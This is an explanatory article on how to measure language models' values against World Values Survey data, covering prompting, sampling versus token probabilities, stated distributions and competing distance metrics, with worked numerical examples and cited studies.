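# How to measure the values of language models reliably: several metrics, repeated sampling and chain-of-thought prompting

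## What does it mean to measure a language model's values?

Language models are computer programs that write text, and people now ask them questions that have no agreed answer, such as how much religion should count in public life or who should get a job when jobs are scarce. In a value evaluation, researchers infer which values a model expresses from its answers, judgments or actions. They commonly do this by giving the model a questionnaire from social science and comparing its answers with those people gave.

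The questionnaire is often the World Values Survey (WVS), an international project that has asked people about their values and beliefs since 1981. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and reached about 95,000 respondents. Interviewers normally visit people at home, although the International Household Survey Network's catalogue lists web and telephone interviews for the United States. The survey appeals to AI researchers because it already provides human answers, broken down by country, to compare with a model's.

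However, the researcher's choices between asking the question and computing the score can change the result. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) examined three of these choices: whether the model reasons before it answers, how its text is sampled from its probabilities, and which metric is used for the comparison.

### From a survey question to a prompt

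The first question in the seventh wave is how important family is "in your life". The interviewer reads out four options, which Our World in Data (2025) gives as very important, rather important, not very important and not important at all, and records the answer as a code from 1 to 4. IHSN also lists codes for "don't know" and "no answer", which the interviewer may record but must not read out.

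Libovický turned this into a prompt, the text that a model receives. He asks how important family is "in human life", explains that 1 means very important and 4 not important at all, and ends with "Say a number from 1 to 4 and nothing else. Family." Asking for the answer alone like this is called direct prompting. The chain-of-thought version begins the same way but continues with "First, provide a step-by-step justification" and a request for the number at the end. Libovický considers the longer form closer to ordinary use, since people chatting with a model seldom want a single digit back.

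Libovický replaced "your life" with "human life" because models tend to refuse questions about their own lives. Someone estranged from their relatives could call family unimportant in their own life but very important in human life, so the model and the survey respondent are not answering quite the same question. The prompt also labels only the two ends of the scale, while the interviewer names all four points. Libovický acknowledges that small differences of this kind can shift a model's answers.

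### How a model arrives at a number

Language models generate text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters such as a digit. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply every time. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs can differ.

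Suppose a model gives the reply "1" a probability of 60%, "2" 30% and "3" 10%. Greedy decoding returns "1" every time. Sampling returns each reply roughly in proportion to its probability, so a hundred samples approximate the 60/30/10 split.

The software applies a temperature *T* by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At 0.7, the value Libovický used, 60/30/10 becomes about 69/26/5. He combined this with nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, in his case 90%. In the invented example, the reply "3" then never appears, and the other two split about 73 to 27. So a model's answer distribution, the share of its answers that falls on each option, depends partly on settings that the researcher chose.

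Chain-of-thought prompting adds another source of variation. The model's final number depends on the justification it writes first, so different sampled justifications can lead to different numbers.

### From replies to a score

The researcher next has to find the answer in each reply. With direct prompting, the answer is usually a digit. Longer replies require rules for extracting the answer, and some don't contain one. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 WVS questions to four models and searched each reply for an explicit number or the exact text of an option before trying looser matches. When the prompt asked how someone from a given country would answer, GPT-5.4 gave a usable answer in 96.7% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 79.0%. The two models' scores are therefore based on somewhat different sets of questions.

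Measuring human values mostly means counting survey answers. In IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) data for Romania, 92.2% of respondents call family very important, 7% call it rather important, and fewer than 1% choose either of the remaining options. Answers about friends vary more. In IHSN's American file, 48% call friends very important, 41.1% rather important, 9.6% not very important and 0.8% not at all important. These percentages come from raw counts, whereas Wedgwood and colleagues leave out people who gave no substantive answer and apply the survey's weights, which adjust for groups that interviewers reached too often or too seldom.

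Rescaling the American answers about friends so that 1 becomes 0 and 4 becomes 1 gives an average of 0.21. A model that replies "very important" scores 0, and its squared distance from that average is 0.044. A model that replies "rather important" scores 0.33, with a squared distance of 0.015. The second model is closer, even though more Americans chose "very important". A metric that compares shares of answers instead of averages can rank the two models in the opposite order.

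Some evaluations don't use human data. Questionnaires such as the Political Compass come with a key that converts the model's answers into a position, which the researcher then reports.

### Three meanings of value alignment

Researchers often call a small distance between a model's answers and human answers "value alignment", but the phrase has no settled meaning. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, yet 90% treated them as measurable, and 91% did not specify whose values they meant. The general pattern is clear, but the exact percentages deserve some caution. Annotators agreed on whether a paper defined values only about 75% of the time, and the sample grew out of four well-known papers on training models with human preferences, so it leans towards training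 and away from surveys.

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of research on values, morality and culture: research that matches a model to the profile of a particular population, and research that treats values as a fairly stable property of the model itself.

The friends example measures **resemblance to a population**, or how closely a model's answers match that population's answers. This measurement always needs a named population, because a model's answers can be close to those of Americans and far from those of Iranians.

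Measuring **conformity to a chosen target** requires someone to choose the target. The AI company Anthropic chose one when it proposed that models should be helpful, honest and harmless. In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) let the public choose by asking people in seven countries how far an AI assistant should align with each of 56 values in settings such as healthcare and education. They then had five models rate the same list. The values people want in an assistant can differ from their own. A devout patient, for example, may not want a medical assistant to promote religion. Agreement between the models and the public was moderate. The best model had an F1 score of 0.529, where 1 is perfect agreement. The human sample was small, with 112 respondents spread over 28 combinations of country and setting, or about four for each.

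**Consistency of the model with itself** is whether it gives compatible answers when a question is repeated or asked in another context. Measuring it requires no human data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that a model can be consistent without closely resembling any national population. They sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the models and the WVS respondents on the same ten value dimensions. Most models were farther from their nearest country than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other. Yet 11 of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than any national population did.

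A consistent answer can also be wrong. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict which emoji belonged to a tweet, repeating each question five times. Both models repeated their most common answer to a question much more often than that answer was correct.

### Why resemblance is not the same as good values

Iran is one of the countries in Libovický's study. According to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) for Iran, about 70% of respondents agreed that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. A model has to agree about as often to match the Iranian answer distribution on this item, so a model that always defended equal access to work would get a worse score.

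This is not limited to one country. *Breaking Down Gender Biases* (2023), a United Nations Development Programme report that draws on World Values Survey data from 80 countries and territories, found that almost half the world's people think men make better political leaders than women, and more than a quarter think it justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The second figure counts everyone who picks 2 or higher on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always"), so it includes people who come close to rejecting it outright. A model that reproduced world opinion faithfully would reproduce these views too.

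Wedgwood and colleagues likewise caution that a high score on their benchmark does not make a model morally or politically "correct", and that the survey answers are not a social ideal. Simulating a poll still requires resemblance, and a developer may want to know whose opinions a chatbot reproduces by default. Whether the model *ought* to resemble those people is a moral question that measuring its distance from survey data cannot settle.

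### How earlier studies asked

Researchers had no common procedure even for the narrower, factual question of resemblance. Libovický listed 25 studies that gave language models standardized surveys. Fifteen sampled replies, five read the probabilities of the answer tokens, three used greedy decoding, one took the ten most probable tokens, and one did not specify its method.

Of the fifteen papers that sampled, seven drew one sample, three drew between 2 and 10, and five drew between 30 and 100. Libovický put a question mark beside the sampling method for seven of the fifteen, and the counts are not always clear either. For example, he lists ten samples for *ValueCompass*, but one version of that paper describes eight differently worded prompts per question, with ten replies to each only to check part of the data.

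The metrics were just as varied. The list gives a comparison metric for sixteen of the studies, which used eight kinds between them, from plain accuracy to several distances between distributions. Two papers could therefore report different degrees of alignment for the same model even if its outputs were the same in both.

### Libovický's experiment

Libovický tested four small models: Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion), EuroLLM (9 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

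He left out questions about income, health and personal experience, reworded others in general terms, and kept the 143 available in all three languages. He wrote the prompts in English and used Google Translate to translate them into German and Czech. Native speakers then corrected the translations against the official WVS versions.

In each run, the model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, which Libovický treated as the counterpart of one survey respondent. This follows a metaphor from earlier work, in which a language model is an ensemble of many agents and each session brings out one of them. It also has a practical use, because researchers need answers from the same run to test whether they correlate. However, late in the questionnaire the model's context contains all its earlier replies, and it may simply stay consistent with them.

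Every model answered direct and chain-of-thought prompts in all three languages, with both greedy decoding and sampling, for a total of 48 set-ups. Libovický compared the answers from each set-up with survey answers from the United States, the United Kingdom, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China. He included Iran and China to check the metrics, since he expected models trained mostly on English text to give answers closer to those of Western countries.

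He used three metrics:

- Mean squared difference (MSD) is the squared distance from the friends example, averaged over all questions.
- KL divergence (KLD) measures how far one answer distribution departs from another, and ignores the order of the options.
- Self-correlation distance, which Libovický introduced, compares how answers to different questions vary together. People who want a larger role for religion in society may also be likelier to say that mothers of young children should stay at home, and the metric registers whether a model's runs show the same links.

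MSD and KLD are marginal metrics because they are computed one question at a time. Self-correlation distance is a structural metric. It requires many runs that differ from each other, so Libovický could compute it only for the sampled replies.

Based on the results, he recommends that researchers use chain-of-thought prompts, sample many replies instead of decoding greedily, and report several metrics, including self-correlation distance. He asks for "dozens" of samples in his abstract but at least 100 in his conclusion.

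The Mistral model dates from 2023 and the other three from 2024. None of them has the built-in reasoning mode that lets many newer models reason before they reply. Asking a model with this mode for "a number and nothing else" no longer guarantees an answer without reasoning, so we need newer evidence to tell whether the advice holds for current models. Researchers also haven't settled on a common practice. In 2026, Wedgwood and colleagues collected 21,008 replies from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models, which works out to one reply for each combination of model, question, country and type of prompt.

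## Should a model's view be read from one reply, many replies or its token probabilities?

A researcher who wants to compare a model with a survey result, such as the 48% of Americans who call friends very important, needs a distribution of answers from the model. At least five methods can produce one, and they can give quite different results for the same model, partly for technical reasons and partly because they measure different things. Repeated replies show what a model tends to say, whereas asking it for percentages tests what it knows about people.

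### One reply or many

Taking a single greedy reply requires the least compute, at one call per question. The option in the reply gets a share of 100% and the others get 0%. A model that gives its top answer a 51% probability therefore looks the same as one that gives it 99%.

Repeated sampling estimates how often a model chooses each option. The researcher asks the question *N* times, counts the *n* replies that choose an option, and takes *n*/*N* as that option's share. This works with any model that returns text, including one that reasons before it answers, but it requires *N* calls per question. The researcher must also decide how to count replies that contain no answer. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) drew ten samples per question and split each unusable reply evenly between the options. Under that rule, a model that always refused to answer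 would get an equal share for every option.

Libovický's results for English prompts and American respondents show how much the choice matters. Lower values mean closer agreement with the survey.

| Model | Prompt | MSD, greedy | MSD, sampled | KLD, greedy | KLD, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Direct | 0.098 | 0.073 | 1.71 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3 | Chain-of-thought | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.68 | 1.47 |
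| Mistral | Direct | 0.094 | 0.041 | 1.80 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | Chain-of-thought | 0.188 | 0.022 | 1.95 | 0.26 |
| EuroLLM | Direct | 0.165 | 0.059 | 1.91 | 0.72 |
| EuroLLM | Chain-of-thought | 0.130 | 0.125 | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Direct | 0.082 | 0.074 | 1.66 | 1.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Chain-of-thought | 0.199 | 0.062 | 1.60 | 1.13 |

Sampling lowered MSD for every model and prompt type, although the change was tiny for EuroLLM with chain-of-thought prompts. KLD fell in seven of the eight rows, but rose from 1.71 to 2.99 for Llama 3 with direct prompts. (Libovický writes that sampled KLD is often two to three times higher than greedy KLD, but his table contradicts this.) Llama 3's KLD also rose with direct prompts in German and Czech, and other models' KLD occasionally rose outside English. For example, when Qwen's answers to direct Czech prompts were compared with those of Czech respondents,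 KLD was 0.60 with greedy decoding and 0.91 with sampling.

Some of the improvement in MSD may come from averaging alone. On the four-point friends question, a greedy reply can only score 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, while the American average is 0.21. An average over many replies can fall between those points. The invented model from earlier, with its 60/30/10 split, averages 0.17. If the researcher averages the replies before squaring the difference, the model's squared distance from the American average is 0.002, compared with 0.044 for the same model's greedy reply.

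Libovický concludes that greedy decoding underestimates alignment. This assumes that the sampled answers are the model's real ones, and their being closer to people's answers doesn't show that. His better argument for sampling is that it is more common in practice, so it is closer to what users see. He also points out that the most probable text need not be typical, because the probability can be spread over many similar texts. This matters most with chain-of-thought prompts, where greedy decoding produces only one justification and one number.

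### Reading the probabilities directly

If the answer is a single token, the researcher can skip the sampling and read the probabilities themselves. The model derives each token's probability from a raw score, or logit. The researcher takes the logits of the option tokens and converts them into shares with the softmax function:

*p*(*k*) = exp(*l*(*k*)) / Σ exp(*l*(*j*))

Here *l*(*k*) is the logit of option *k*, and the sum runs over all the options. Logits of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2 for "1", "2" and "3" give about 60%, 30% and 10%. One call gives the whole distribution without sampling error. If the model always starts its reply with one of the options, *n*/*N* at a temperature of 1 approaches this distribution as *N* grows.

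Models often don't begin their reply with one of the option tokens, and a softmax over only those tokens hides this. If a model has a 95% chance of opening with "I" and a 5% chance of opening with a number, the calculation rescales that 5% to 100%. The researcher can also pick the wrong token. Shen and colleagues found that some models, such as Bloomz, give a higher probability to "A" with a space in front of it, which is a different token from a plain "A". Switching between the two sets of tokens could change the top answer to more than half the questions.

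Token probabilities are also not always available. Anyone can read all the probabilities of an open-weight model, whose parameters can be downloaded, but companies that offer a model only through an online interface (an API) may return some of them or none. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) note in *Survey Response Generation* that OpenAI's API returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so an unlikely option could be missing. They had ten open-weight models predict the political attitudes of individual Americans and Germans, and compared eight ways of getting survey answers across 32 million simulated responses. Methods that read token probabilities did poorly with the smaller models, partly because they produced more invalid answers. Invalid answers were especially common with reasoning models.

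Reasoning also changes what the probabilities mean. Since the final number depends on the justification before it, the overall share of option *k* is an average over every justification *r* that the model might write:

*p*(*k*) = Σ *p*(*r*) × *p*(*k* given *r*)

Nobody can list all the possible justifications, so the researcher has to sample them anyway.

Perplexity scoring extends the token method to whole answers, such as "A. Strongly agree". The researcher supplies each answer in turn and reads the probability that the model assigns to every token in it. For an answer of *m* tokens, perplexity is the product of those probabilities raised to the power −1/*m*, so it is low when the model finds the text predictable. Shen and colleagues turn perplexities into shares by inverting them and rescaling:

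*p*(*k*) = (1/ppl(*k*)) / Σ (1/ppl(*j*))

This method suits models that only continue text and don't follow instructions. In Shen and colleagues' tests, it was also the least sensitive to changes in the prompt, on average. However, it takes one pass per option and needs probabilities for text that the researcher wrote, so it can't be used on closed models that don't expose them.

The shares produced by perplexity scoring also differ from how often the model would give each answer. The inverse of perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Using it keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they are long, but it flattens the distribution. Suppose one answer has token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, and another has 0.2 and 0.95. The model would write the first in full 45% of the time and the second 19% of the time, which is 70 to 30 after rescaling. Perplexity scoring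 gives 61 to 39.

### Asking the model for percentages

The researcher can also ask the model to state the distribution by writing a percentage for each option. This takes one call and doesn't require access to token probabilities. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used stated distributions to compare models with the populations of 66 countries and regions in the WVS. They avoided token probabilities because these require special access and earlier work had found them badly calibrated.

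In that earlier work, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model to simulate a biased coin with a stated chance of heads. The model's token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated odds, even though the prompt gave those odds. The results were much closer when the model wrote out the percentages or a string of 30 simulated flips.

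Meister and colleagues had five models predict the opinions of groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a given country. They scored the predictions by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. GPT-4 scored 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote 30 simulated answers in a row, and 0.550 when they read its token probabilities. Its token probabilities were less accurate than giving every option an equal share, which would have scored 0.363. Meister and colleagues call the difference between stating a distribution and writing simulated answers the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Part of this gap is unavoidable with only 30 answers, since 30 random draws from the true distribution would score 0.115.

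The gap persists in newer models. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a single answer that should be A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. For some distributions, the top option's logit was 14 points ahead of the next, so a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and the API allows at most 2.

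Training a text predictor to be an assistant appears to make it worse at sampling from a requested distribution. In all three model families that Jang and colleagues compared, the version tuned to follow instructions did worse than its base model. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the average total variation distance from the requested distribution rose from 0.20 to 0.54 after tuning. Libovický tested the tuned version of this model and close relatives of the other two.

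Simulated surveys can seriously misrepresent people's opinions. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, once for each of 100 invented people. The pooled answers were a distance of 0.46 from the real distributions of answers, compared with 0.22 when the model described those distributions directly.

But a model that fails to imitate a 70/30 coin can still report its own view accurately. In a value evaluation, nobody tells the model what share of its answers should be "very important". If it calls family very important 100 times out of 100, its replies are an accurate record of how it answers, even though they poorly simulate Romanians, 7% of whom chose "rather important".

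### Knowing what people think

In their 2025 study, Liu, Kaneko and Chu treated the stated distribution as the model's own opinion. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), they instead describe it as the model's knowledge of a group, and the token probabilities as the model's behavior. They asked three models to answer as people from particular countries. On 37% of the WVS questions, the top answer in the stated distribution differed from the answer with the highest token probability. A stated distribution can therefore match a country well even if the model itself would give a different answer.

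The stated distributions fit the surveys better than the token probabilities did. Their average alignment scores ranged from 0.843 to 0.875, depending on the model, compared with 0.765 to 0.804 for the token probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. The two methods' top answers were about equally close to the most common human answer, so the stated distributions scored higher because their spread was closer to that of people's answers. Average entropy, which is higher when answers are more evenly spread, was 0.766 for people, 0.83 to 0.87 for stated distributions and 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities.

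A flat distribution can also score well for the wrong reason. When the prompt named no country, OLMo 3.1's stated distributions matched Mongolia second best among 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers happen to be spread almost evenly, so a flat guess is close to them.

Liu and colleagues propose a weighted mix of the model's stated distribution and its token probabilities. Averaged over six models and three sets of survey questions, the mix kept the top answer from the token probabilities 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the stated distribution alone. However, its total variation distance from human answers was higher, at 33.8% compared with 28.8%. The mix may be a good compromise for simulating a survey, but it represents neither the model's stated distribution nor its token probabilities.

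Current models still tend to describe populations better than they simulate them. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BehaviorBench* on nine tasks from economic games and a personality questionnaire. They prompted each model repeatedly and pooled its answers to get a simulated distribution, and asked it once about the whole population to get a stated one. They measured the error by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far along the scale the model's answers would have to move to match the human ones. When Claude Opus 5 was given only people's demographics, its simulated distribution for the personality questions was 0.73 from the human one, and its stated distribution was 0.36 from it.

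The advantage of stated distributions disappeared when the model had a lot of information about each person. Given 49 of someone's 50 answers and asked for the last one, Claude Opus 5 did slightly better by simulation (0.34 against 0.39, where lower is better). Centaur-70B, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, was another exception. It ranked second on simulated distributions and last on stated ones, so a model can learn to answer like a varied population without being able to describe one. Across models, the two rankings correlated at 0.51, which is too low to use one in place of the other.

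If a model describes a distribution of answers incorrectly, repeating the request doesn't correct the error. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to produce the whole distribution of security experts' answers to a survey. Random variation between runs could not explain the difference between the models' distributions and the experts' answers, so the errors were systematic.

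Some commercial models report probabilities as part of their normal output, but these can be inaccurate. Wu and Xiao (2026) tested one such model, Jev, in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* They asked it how a randomly drawn member of a Pew survey panel had answered two-option questions. Jev gave a 32% probability that the member had medical debt, close to the true share of 30%. It gave a 57% probability that the member considered men and women similar in their approach to parenting, but the true share was 33.5%. The study covers a small, selected set of questions and one version of one model, so errors elsewhere may be larger or smaller.

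Wu and Xiao also stress that a probability for one person's unknown answer differs from the frequency of that answer in a population. A forecaster might give the same 50% whether the population is evenly split or nearly unanimous in a direction the forecaster doesn't know.

### Which method suits which question

| Method | Access needed | Calls per question | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy reply | Text, with sampling turned off | 1 | Trying out prompts, or testing a system that runs greedily |
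| Repeated sampling | Text | *N* | What a model tends to say |
| Option token probabilities | Token probabilities | 1 | How a model leans when it answers immediately |
| Perplexity of whole answers | Probabilities for supplied text | 1 per option | Models that don't follow instructions |
| Stated distribution | Text | 1 | What a model knows about a population |

Most of the studies above judge a method by how closely its results match people's answers, and the stated distribution usually does best on this test. The test suits survey simulation but not measuring a model's own values, because the method that makes a model look most human isn't necessarily the one that describes it best. Ahnert and colleagues say explicitly that they want to simulate human respondents, not evaluate the model.

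For a value evaluation, repeated sampling is the best default, ideally with the same settings that the model's users get. It is the only one of the five methods that records the spread of a model's actual replies and still works when the model reasons before answering. Token probabilities are a reasonable shortcut for direct prompts if the researcher first samples some replies to confirm that they begin with an answer option.

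A stated distribution is also worth collecting, but it should be reported separately and the prompt should name a population, since otherwise it isn't clear whose percentages the model is giving. A model might correctly state that about half of Americans call friends very important and still give that answer itself every time. A single alignment score would hide the difference between what the model knows about Americans and how it answers itself. Collecting both kinds of result taklittle extra programming, since *QSTN* (2025), a software toolkit for giving questionnaires to language models, supports single answers, token probabilities and stated distributions.

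## Why do measures of agreement with people contradict each other?

Once researchers have a model's answer distribution, they can use several metrics to measure how far it is from people's answers. Each metric leaves out part of the difference, so one model can score better than another on one metric and worse on a different one.

### One question, two models

Suppose 10% of people answer 1 on a four-point scale, 40% answer 2, 40% answer 3 and 10% answer 4. Model B answers 1 half of the time and 4 the other half, so it never answers 2 or 3, although 80% of people do. Model C answers 1 and 2 40% of the time each, and 3 and 4 10% of the time each. It covers the whole scale, as people do, but leans towards the low end.

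| Metric (lower means closer) | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| MSD between averages | 0 | 0.04 |
| MSD of single replies | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| KLD from model to people | 1.61 | 0.42 |
| KLD from people to model | infinite | 0.42 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Normalized Wasserstein distance | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Model B gets a perfect score in the first row and loses in all the others.

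### What an average hides

With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as in the friends example, let *m*(*q*) be the model's average on question *q* and *h*(*q*) people's average. For *Q* questions:

MSD = (1/*Q*) × Σ (*m*(*q*) − *h*(*q*))²

People in the example average 0.5. Model B also averages 0.5 because its extreme answers cancel out, so its MSD is 0. Model C averages 0.3, a difference of 0.2, so its MSD is 0.04. This version of MSD gives a moderate population and a polarized one the same score if their averages are equal. It is also meaningless for options without an order, such as a list of religions.

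The researcher could instead square the difference for each reply separately and then take the average. For one question, this gives:

average of (*x* − *h*)² = (*m* − *h*)² + variance of the model's replies

Here *x* is a single reply. The added variance raises model B's score from 0 to 0.25 and model C's from 0.04 to 0.14, which reverses their order. A worse flaw in this version is that a model that answered 2 every time would get a better score (0.03) than one that reproduced people's answers perfectly (0.07, the variance of people's own answers).

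Libovický squares the differences between "the scores sampled from the model" and the population averages, which could mean that he used either single replies or the average of several. When he compares two countries, he almost certainly uses averages for both, because his MSD between Americans and Britons is only 0.009, whereas the variance of American answers to the friends question alone is about 0.05. If he computed the models' MSDs from single replies, the variance of those replies inflates them, so they can't be compared with the MSDs between countries.

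### Why KL divergence has two values

KLD compares the shares of each option. With *m*(*k*) as the model's share for option *k* and *p*(*k*) as people's share, KLD from model to people is:

KLD = Σ *m*(*k*) × ln(*m*(*k*)/*p*(*k*))

For model C, option 1 contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or 0.55. Option 3 contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or −0.14. The model's shares for the other two options match people's, so they contribute nothing, and the total is 0.42.

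Swapping *m* and *p* gives KLD from people to model, which usually has a different value. KLD from model to people is high when the model often gives answers that few people give, while KLD from people to model is high when the model rarely gives answers that many people give. Model B never answers 2 or 3, so calculating KLD from people to model involves dividing by zero, and the result is infinite. KLD from model to people is also infinite if the model chooses an option that no survey respondent chose.

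Researchers can avoid infinite values by replacing zeros with a small number, but the result depends on the number they choose. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), for example, adds one ten-billionth to every option when a calculation returns infinity, and then rescales the shares. With that constant, model B's KLD from people to model would be 17.4, and with a constant of 0.001 it would be 4.5. In a 143-question survey like Libovický's, one question with a value of 17.4 adds 0.12 to the average, which is more than the 0.07 he reports between Americans and Britons in one direction.

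Answer options often have a frequency of zero in a model's replies. A small sample can miss an unlikely option, and nucleus sampling can exclude one completely, so drawing more replies won't always help.

KLD can change when the two distributions are reversed. In Libovický's own human data, KLD between Americans and Britons is 0.07 in one direction and 0.15 in the other. Germany is closer to Czechia (0.17) than to the United States (0.21) in one direction, but closer to the United States (0.16) than to Czechia (0.22) in the other. Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025) warned in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* that reversing the distributions could likewise change a conclusion about how well a model represents people.

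Libovický doesn't state which direction of KLD he used for the models or how he handled zeros. A greedy reply leaves every option except the chosen one at zero, so KLD from people to model would be infinite on almost every question. All the greedy values he reports are finite, so he must have computed KLD from model to people, replaced the zeros, or both. Anyone who wants to compare a new model with his figures needs to know which he did.

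### Metrics that stay finite

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them. If *a*(*k*) is the average of *m*(*k*) and *p*(*k*), then:

JSD = ½ KLD(*m* to *a*) + ½ KLD(*p* to *a*)

The midpoint is zero only where both distributions are zero, so the result is always finite. It is also the same whichever distribution comes first. With base-2 logarithms, as in the table above, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no option.

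Some researchers report the square root of this value, the Jensen–Shannon distance, and both are abbreviated JSD. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), which compares the opinions reward models favor with people's opinions, uses the distance and explains the difference in a footnote. For model C, the divergence is 0.14 and the distance is 0.37, so a reader who confuses them could badly misjudge the model.

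Total variation distance, which Meister and colleagues used to compare stated and simulated opinions, is simpler:

TVD = ½ Σ |*m*(*k*) − *p*(*k*)|

Total variation is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. For model B, this is 80%, because the answers that people gave as 2 or 3 are all at the ends of the scale in the model's distribution. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behavior, uses total variation instead of KLD because total variation stays finite when a model gives no probability to an answer that people give.

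*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on predicting disagreement between human annotators, also changed its metric. Previous editions used cross-entropy, which equals KLD from people to model plus the entropy of people's answers, so a perfect prediction doesn't score zero unless everyone agrees. The 2025 edition replaced it with Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance, and used Wasserstein distance for the datasets with ordered scales.

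The choice between these metrics doesn't always affect the conclusion. When *SimBench* repeated its comparison of models with Jensen–Shannon divergence and a rank correlation, the results were consistent with those from total variation. However, none of the three accounts for how far apart two answers are on the scale, so they are unlikely to expose an error that depends on that distance.

### Distance along the scale

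KLD, JSD and total variation don't take the order of the answer options into account. If everyone answers "strongly agree", a model that always answers "agree" gets the same score as one that always answers "strongly disagree". *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) rejects KLD and JSD for this reason and uses Wasserstein distance.

Wasserstein distance measures how many steps, on average, a model's answers must move to match people's. For Model C, 30% of the answers must move two steps, from 1 to 3, which averages 0.6 steps per answer. Dividing by three, the length of the scale, gives a normalized distance of 0.20. For Model B, 40% of the answers must move from 1 to 2 and another 40% from 4 to 3, which averages 0.8 steps and gives a normalized distance of 0.27.

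For a scale of *K* options, the same calculation is:

*W* = (1/(*K* − 1)) × Σ |*F*ₘ(*k*) − *F*ₚ(*k*)|

Here *F*ₘ(*k*) is the share of the model's answers at option *k* or below, and *F*ₚ(*k*) is the same share for people.

Wasserstein distance and total variation can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose people are evenly split between calling something "very important" and "rather important". One model always answers "rather important". Another answers "very important" 50% of the time, "rather important" 10% and "not important at all" 40%. The second model is closer to people by total variation (0.4 versus 0.5), because fewer of its answers would have to change to match people's. The first is closer by Wasserstein distance (0.17 versus 0.27), because its errors are much smaller.

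The formula treats all neighboring options as equally far apart. On a four-point agreement scale, moving from "agree" to "disagree" counts as much as moving from "strongly agree" to "agree", although only the first move changes agreement into disagreement. When options have no natural order, the distance depends on the arbitrary order in which they are listed. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues object to using the metric for multiple-choice questions.

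It also gives moderately good scores to models that avoid taking a position. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes a question about religion on which 37% of middle-aged American men chose 10 on a scale from 1 to 10. The model chose 5 in 90% of its answers. Because 5 is at most five steps from any answer on the scale, a model that always chose it could not score above 0.56 for any population, whereas one that always chose 10 could score as high as 1. Researchers who compare a model with many countries should therefore check whether a moderately good score everywhere comes from answering in the middle.

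### Too little diversity, or too much

A large distance doesn't tell the researcher whether the model's answers are too similar to each other or too scattered. Response variance does. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, define it as:

*V* = (1/*Q*) × Σ Var(*q*)/range(*q*)²

Var(*q*) is the variance of the answers to question *q*, and range(*q*) is the difference between the highest and lowest options. Researchers compute *V* once for the model and once for people, and compare the two. In the worked example, people's variance is 0.07, model C's is 0.10 and model B's is 0.25.

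Williams and colleagues compared two ways of making the small model Phi-3 answer like ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. They either described the group in the prompt or used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3 trained on Reddit posts from communities for each group. They drew 500 replies to each of 193 WVS questions. OpinionGPT's answers were closer to people's for most groups, but often more varied than theirs. Describing the group in the prompt made Phi-3's answers less varied than they were without a description. When prompted to answer as a liberal, it gave the same answer every time on 17 questions.

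Raising the temperature helped only a little. When it was raised from 0.6 to 1.0 for the prompted model, the average variance rose from 0.068 to 0.078 and the average distance from people fell from 0.235 to 0.213. The model also gave more invalid replies.

Variance needs an ordered scale. Entropy doesn't, since it depends only on how evenly the answers are spread over the options:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*k*) × log₂ *p*(*k*)

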